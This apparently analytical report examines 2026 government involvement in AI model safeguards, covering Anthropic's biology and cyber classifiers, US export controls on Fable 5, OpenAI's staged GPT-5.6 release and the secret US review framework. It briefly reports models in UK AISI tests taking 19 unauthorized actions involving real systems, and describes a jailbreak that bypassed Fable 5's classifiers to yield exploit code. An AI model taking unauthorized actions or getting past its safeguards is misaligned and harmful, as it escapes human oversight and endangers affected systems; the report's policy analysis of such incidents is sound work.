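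Because of that doubt, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions instead. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate many legitimate users but preferred it to delaying the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and retrained the classifier on it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic also checked that it still generally caught harmful and ambiguous requests. If it does, most of the biology questions diverted at launch were ones the company now considers acceptable.

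People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework gained most from the change. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic also continued to block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. How wide to make that margin depends on how much one minds delaying honest research, which intelligence about foreign weapons programmes cannot settle.

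The post refers to the American government mainly as an authority on the threat. Anthropic cited the US intelligence agencies' public assessment for 2026, in which the agencies said that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic had taken advice on the new rules from experts inside and outside the company, but it did not name them or credit any public body. Yet it had added other safeguards to the same model after a government directive in June. It published its reasons, a diagram of how the boundary had moved and the size of the reduction, but not the text of the rules.

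Officials are more visibly involved in deciding who is exempt from these rules. On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to set up an access programme that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and that the first participants had enrolled. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply for the latest version through its Life Sciences Verification Program. A virologist whose request Fable refuses may therefore depend on a vetting process that the government helped create, even if no official advised on the refusal.

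### Who can check the line?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covered biological misuse among other harms. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counted five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for work at a military research institute that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic could not establish whether the research in these cases was legitimate. In the months before its report, it banned the accounts because missing a real weapons project could be far worse than stopping a harmless one.

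An intelligence agency might know what such an institute does. Anthropic shares information with authorities in some cases, but its head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company still did not know whether the virus research was meant for a weapon. But Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. He wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable. People who have spent their careers on weapons defence can describe the danger well, but they may give less weight to the treatments that a restriction delays. A developer has good reason to consult doctors and working biologists as well.

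Some critics say governments do too little here. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, objecting that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Gounder, a physician, also stressed that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails. Their complaint and the complaint about secret official standards can both be right, because a company can rely on secret advice for one rule and have no public law to follow for another.

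The case for deferring to NNSA on nuclear questions is strong. Without its help, Anthropic would have had to guess which details matter, and could easily have been both too strict with students and too lax with weapons builders. Keeping the indicators secret also has a purpose, since a published list would show people which subjects officials consider sensitive and how to avoid detection. But the arrangement lets a private company apply a standard that its users cannot read. Someone whose conversation the company flags by mistake cannot argue that the standard is too broad, and may never learn that a government agency helped write it.

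Deference to officials is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for biology. Few people need details of weapon design for ordinary work, and NNSA has knowledge that outsiders cannot lawfully obtain. In biology, dangerous and beneficial research overlap more, so a cautious rule blocks more useful research, and secret knowledge is less helpful in deciding where the rule should stop. If officials began to help write Anthropic's biology rules, as they did its nuclear rule, the company would owe users a fuller explanation than "the experts advised it".

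Some checks are possible despite the secrecy. Reviewers with clearance who work outside NNSA could compare its indicators with the classified evidence and say publicly whether the list is broader than it needs to be. People without clearance could measure how often honest users are refused by asking a model a large set of harmless questions from medicine, engineering and history, which would expose no secrets. That method would not work for a classifier that flags conversations silently, as the nuclear one may do, because users never see the flags, so Anthropic or NNSA would have to publish the counts. The public knows about the false flags during the Middle East crisis only because Anthropic chose to mention them.

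## What happened when Washington restricted tested models in June 2026?

In June 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's rules on hacking under much more pressure than it faced in August, when it rewrote the model's biology rules largely by its own choice. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it, although American officials had helped test its safeguards before the launch. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

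### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend computer systems. The public launch depended on Fable's safeguards, because the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on those safeguards. It also set the classifiers cautiously, so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

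Testers then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they included the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Anthropic gave only a combined total of hours, which does not show how much testing officials did.

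After the launch, researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, found a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that their findings reached the government through Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Officials showed the findings to the NSA and afterward believed they had proof of a serious problem.

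*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a frantic day in which senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not agree. A White House official said Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

The two sides disagree about how those calls went. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.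 Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that asks for evidence before withdrawing a product may look evasive to officials who think they already have enough evidence.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. As worded, the ban would also have applied to British officials at UK AISI, who had helped test the safeguards.

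### The legal instrument

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, set up only a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. The Commerce Department therefore relied on export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. The bureau does not have to publish a general rule first.

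Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said such letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order went far beyond the countries that regulation lists, and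 applied to a Canadian accountant on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

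The department could reply that foreign rivals can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on many of an existing model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct it from the program. The comparison is good but may not settle the matter, because a rival could gain much more from distilling a leading AI model than from taking apart ordinary software.

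Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business reported a more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If that was right, anyone who learned the method could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders.

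Anthropic maintained that the method did not give access to anything so dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

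Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and similarly found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the particular flaws Amazon reported, because a bypass adds little danger if it yields only what people can get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because repeating the easy examples on weaker models would not have revealed whether the same method also worked on harder flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic wrote that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The officials who disagreed spoke anonymously and did not publish their evidence. The public record therefore supports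 Anthropic's account, although the company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion.

The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
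- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people could obtain the method.

Amazon's method would score low on the first two if Anthropic described it correctly. But officials need not accept the scale. Anthropic had just lost its main new product for nearly three weeks, so it had good reason to propose a scale that starts by comparing a jailbreak with what rival products can do.

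The government may have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That concern would fit the regulation on military intelligence better than Amazon's report does, but the claim rests on that one anonymous source.

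Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. On this view, Anthropic's own judgment about the model's dangers had given officials a reason to override its decision about who could use it.

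Kessler told Congress that the order came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, handled such assessments. He did not say what CAISI had found before 12 June.

### The models' return and the new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides negotiated for two and a half weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing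 had to wait while the company kept negotiating for them.

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which would make sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. They knew which organisations would get Mythos, but anybody could sign up for Fable, so they had to rely on its safeguards.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

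Anthropic had also trained a new safety classifier while, in its words, "working closely with the government". The classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only that method. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the classifier's benefit. The company promised to reduce false positives over the following weeks, but until then programmers in any country could lose Fable's help with a routine bug.

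The new classifier's benefit depends on which flaws the bypass could expose, which is disputed. Opus 4.8, which now answers the blocked requests, is one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. If the bypass could expose only flaws of that kind, the classifier inconveniences honest programmers for very little benefit, because the weaker model can still find them. If the bypass could also have exposed harder flaws, sending those requests to a weaker model is a sensible precaution. The government could have strengthened its case considerably by showing, even in general terms, that the bypass could expose harder flaws.

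Anthropic's written policy on hacking may not have changed much, since the company had always intended Fable to block the behaviour in Amazon's report as part of its safety margin. But in practice the rule users encounter is whatever the classifiers block, and Anthropic said the new ones would "target and block more cybersecurity tasks". Officials did not write a refusal rule themselves, but without their order Anthropic would probably not have made this change so quickly, because it regarded the behaviour as low-risk and many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad.

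### "Agree" and "approve"

Anthropic and Lutnick described the end of the dispute differently. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The company was reporting the researchers' finding about the safeguards for them. CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement, so readers cannot see what its staff tested, what they compared the safeguards with, or whether they attached any conditions. The word "agree" also suggests that Anthropic chose the phrase "extraordinarily strong", though the researchers may have been happy with it.

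Anthropic's sentence covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, they were praising protections that their own department had found inadequate less than three weeks before. CAISI and the export bureau may have reached different conclusions, or the researchers may have formed their view only after the order. Safeguards can also be very strong and still not strong enough for a model like this one. Anthropic's account does not show which explanation is right.

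Lutnick's language was closer to a licensing authority's. On X, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. His decision had legal force, because until he withdrew the controls, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers. But the department had only stopped objecting to the models' export, which is narrower than assuring customers that they were safe.

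Neither statement establishes that the government approved the model because its scientists had found the safeguards excellent, though a customer who read the two together might conclude that. Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls, and Lutnick's conditions concerned Anthropic's future conduct as well as the state of the model.

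### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when officials asked it to limit the launch. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need official approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The request came from the White House cyber office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to Mythos's.

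On 26 June, the day some organisations regained Mythos 5, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 unnamed companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording leaves open whether officials approved the companies or were only told who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent officials names and they gave feedback. The government therefore had a say in who could use the model, although OpenAI drew up the list.

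OpenAI gave more than one reason for the limited launch. Near the start of its announcement, it wrote that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Further down, it cited its own uncertainty about how people might misuse the model as a reason for "a phased release". Anyone who read only the later passage could have thought the limits came from OpenAI's own judgment of the danger. But Altman wrote on X that the company had been planning an open launch, and OpenAI had rated the flagship version, Sol, below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

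In a post that SmarterX quoted, Altman called a required preview period for further testing "not a bad idea", but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The distinction is sensible because extra time for testing can reveal weaknesses that affect everyone, whereas a list of approved customers also decides who benefits first. For nearly two weeks, the chosen companies could look for flaws in their own systems with a model that their competitors could not use. Officials might have had good reasons to choose, say, a power company before a games studio, but they published no criteria.

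Members of Congress raised similar objections. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding, company by company, who could have the newest model, without a law or any oversight. Roytburg and Nolan noted that Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already accused the government of turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". His phrase fits the export order against Anthropic better than the request to OpenAI, because the request was not a legal order.

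CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases belonged entirely to the companies.

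A week earlier, Lutnick had written that he had helped "approve" Fable 5. The two statements can be reconciled, because Fable had been under a legal ban and GPT-5.6 had not. But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also said it had a green light from the government. The company seems to have treated the government's answer as permission, even though the White House refused to call it that.

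OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but did not say what they were. They may have included new refusals or better monitoring, or may have been only minor repairs. Anthropic had told its users that they would see more false positives, but OpenAI's users had no comparable account of what the talks had changed for them.

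### What the earlier tests were worth

Both companies had let the government examine their models before launch, but neither gained any protection by doing so. US officials helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them, and the US government still restricted the model three days after its release. OpenAI gave the government previews for a month, then received a request it had not foreseen.

No testing agreement had promised anything else, and a government would be unwise to make such a promise. Attackers find new methods after a test ends, so officials need to be free to change their minds. In Fable's case, though, the department did not say what level of risk had led it to act or what would have persuaded it to wait, so other developers cannot tell from the order how strong their own safeguards need to be. Anthropic had argued on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall,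 because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some jailbreaks and applying that standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a transparent and fair process for using it.

Other developers may have learned more from these cases about how to respond to officials than about safeguards. Anthropic did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and received a legal order the same day. OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked and faced no order. Two cases cannot prove that compliance made the difference, especially since OpenAI was dealing with officials before its launch, while Anthropic's model was already on sale. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools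 at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route set out in the executive order.

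## How voluntary are the American and British arrangements?

The route Kessler had in mind is formally voluntary. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable hacking models before release. A company deciding whether to accept will also consider what officials could do to it if it refused, which is a great deal in the United States and very little in Britain.

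### Section 3, clause by clause

Less than two weeks before he signed the order, Trump rejected an earlier version because he worried that it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was a cut in the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

Under section 3(a) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed it, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. CAISI, which has tested more models than any other American agency named so far, does not appear in the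 text. Its parent body, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process but no role in deciding which models are covered.

Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, noted that the order sets no deadline for the government's answer and gives developers little ability to challenge it. The designation is only a finding about what a model can do. The NSA can make it without concluding that releasing the model would be unsafe, and it does not forbid release.

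Under Section 3(b), a developer may choose to ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may also choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The chosen companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. If the government had first used a full 30 days, the public would have waited 43 days from the handover to the government. The clause does not require officials to reach a verdict by the end of their access, or the developer to respond to anything they find.

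The developer can also choose the trusted partners jointly with the government. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere in the order Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with access. But the order contains no criteria for choosing between a bank and a utility, no way for either to apply, and no procedure for settling disagreements between the developer and the government. Wilson Sonsini warned prospective partners that the government may want sensitive information and continuing collaboration in return, which a large bank with a legal department will find easier to manage than a rural hospital.

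In section 3(c) of the order, Trump states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot claim a licensing power under section 3, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its power under export law against Fable 5. When a White House official denied in July that OpenAI had needed permission to release GPT-5.6, Axios described the order as barring any mandatory licensing, which goes further than the text does.

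Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer whose review ran past 30 days, or a utility that officials left off the partner list, could not sue under the order alone.

Section 3 of the order covers only hacking. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers, but a model that was excellent at virology and poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order therefore has no threshold for biological risk and no process for choosing which biologists get early access, although by August the government was helping Anthropic set up an access programme for life scientists.

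### The August framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials presented it to companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies were among those at the meeting, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Before the meeting, the White House cyber office had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Data Privacy + Security Insider wrote that the three companies jointly submitted edits.

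The White House decided not to publish the framework, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it had withheld the framework (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" could include biology, though *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They want to review models that are nearly ready for release,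 and they expect secure storage and detailed records of who uses a model during the review.

The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, taking part could disrupt developers' work, because they use unreleased models themselves and might have to do without their best one for a month.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no interest in pleasing Washington. But the exclusion also covers American open models, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some smaller developers also told Nolan they worry that customers might prefer closed models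 that look "government-approved". The review is not supposed to end in approval, but customers who cannot read the framework could easily think it does.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the clearest example of the review in practice. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the process productive. He said the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it." Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

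Two days before the launch, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and that only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first. The company presented these as decisions under its own safety framework and did not mention the government's review. It is unclear whether officials asked for any of the limits or helped choose the first organisations.

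A week after the launch, developers still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or which models were covered, according to sources who spoke to Axios. One source summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". There was also no public standard for reporting incidents, whereas European law requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

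It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to Axios' inquiry (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In September, the White House reportedly made a request that delayed UK AISI's access to new models by 17 days, which suggests that Washington did not think its closest testing partner was entitled to see them at the same time.

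### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A developer that declines a review breaks no rule, but it may still face consequences, most obviously a later government order. Wilson Sonsini considers any model designated for its hacking ability a "strong candidate" for export controls, so a company that volunteers its model may be supplying the evidence for a restriction. Declining is not much safer, because the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 seven weeks before the benchmark was due. The president can also demand information from companies about technologies that matter to national security. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make AI developers report on their models.

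Developers could foresee government intervention. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI announced their CAISI agreements one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The timing is weak evidence that the reports prompted the agreements, since companies do not negotiate such agreements in a day. Anthropic's behaviour after the June restrictions is better evidence that government pressure influences developers' cooperation. When the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic promised closer collaboration on pre-release testing, although it had given officials access to Fable 5 before the launch.

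Government contracts also put pressure on developers. CISA can issue cybersecurity directives that bind federal agencies, and Wilson Sonsini noted that agencies often write these into their contracts, so a voluntary practice could become a condition of selling to the government. The government has also used its position as a customer against a developer. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about testing, and a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", so officials' power to apply this kind of pressure has limits. But lawsuits are slow, and a developer can lose government business in the meantime.

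Concern for reputation also puts pressure on companies to take part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models, as other developers had. By August Meta was at the framework meeting. It may have given in to the pressure or simply wanted a say in the rules. Either way, as more companies join, those that haven't become more conspicuous.

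The courts could eventually make refusal expensive even if the administration does nothing. In a negligence case, an American court asks whether a company took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, though a court can also find that a whole industry was careless. If criminals used an unreviewed model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned of this kind of development when it described the order as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow" and said that widely used voluntary schemes tend to become standards of care.

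The same reasoning could help a developer that took part. The developer could present the review to a jury as proof of its caution, even though no official had approved the release. The review would then give the developer's case some public authority, though no one in government had decided that it should. Both sides would find it hard to prove how careful the review was, because its terms are unpublished and its benchmark is classified.

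These pressures differ in strength. The liability argument is still a prediction, and reputation matters less to a company with loyal customers, but export law already took a leading model off the market for nearly three weeks in June. That gives developers a good reason to agree to a voluntary review, even if they would have agreed anyway.

### Speed, secrecy and the freedom to refuse

The administration has a reasonable case for some of this. New models arrive every few weeks, and Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI in the three years since Altman first testified there, so officials who waited for one would have missed several generations of models. A public benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the United States most, and would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. The developer also keeps the legal right to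 refuse, and to release its model whatever the reviewers think, which it would not have under a licensing system.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark than for the rest of the framework. The government could publish a deadline for its answer, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and a list of the offices that take part in a review without helping an attacker. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the public cannot judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework. The first problem may be unavoidable when testing for secret threats, but the government could easily fix the second.

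Critics who disagree about regulation have objected to the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Thierer fears that officials will demand too much and the group fears they will demand too little, but neither can check without seeing the framework.

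The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on the NSA director's roles in helping to set the standard and then deciding which models meet it. No outside experts are in a position to catch a mistake. Many regulators also write and apply standards, but they generally publish the standard, invite comments on it and defend their decisions in court. The order provides for none of these checks.

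The Federation proposed that research centres which work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions. This arrangement would help with technical errors but less with political ones, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The Federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, which would cost little and make favouritism easier to spot.

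### Britain's promised law

British ministers can't order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, but they have been promising legislation for some time. In July 2025, Clark, a minister in the science department, answered a question about mandatory pre-deployment testing by writing that the government would bring forward an AI bill to deliver on its manifesto commitment (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That October, Narayan answered a question about the effects of making testing mandatory by saying that UK AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

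The government's best argument for not legislating yet is that developers do cooperate. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that on 6 August he was still defending the voluntary system and declining to rule out a law. Because the system depends on developers' consent, ministers could only try to persuade another company that refused to take part, or one of those three if it changed its mind.

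Voters seem readier for legislation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported YouGov polling in which about three-quarters of the public supported giving the institute statutory powers, and 90 per cent wanted developers to get approval before training the most powerful models. These are large majorities, although people often support safety rules in polls that do not mention the cost. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* also called for ministers to put UK AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers.

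In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests in which the models had internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In ten of the tests, the models took a total of 19 actions that nobody had authorized, some of which involved real people and systems. The institute found no resulting harm. The incidents strengthened the case for a law by showing why someone should examine such models before their public release. They also showed that testing can be dangerous, so a law that put duties only on developers would miss part of the problem.

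British testing is more voluntary in practice than American testing, because developers have less to fear from the British government. The leading developers are mostly American, and the US government has a power over their exports that Britain cannot match. A developer that refused UK AISI would lose some useful advice and some goodwill. The 17 days in September showed this difference, since a request from the US government was enough to interrupt access that the British government had no legal right to demand.

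### What a statute would add

To write a testing law, Parliament would first need to decide which developers must hand over a model, how long before release, and whether they must also provide the tools and network access that turn it into an agent. eWeek noted that this last choice matters because the July incidents depended on such tools. The law could also give the state a deadline for finishing a test and set penalties for leaking a company's secrets. A developer would then know in advance what cooperation involved, and could not gain an advantage over its competitors by offering less.

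A duty to give reasons would have made a large difference to Anthropic in June, when it received an order that did not explain the danger. Officials could give the company a full explanation and publish a shorter version without the sensitive details. Even the shorter version would let other developers see what kind of risk leads to a restriction and let users know that a new refusal came from the government.

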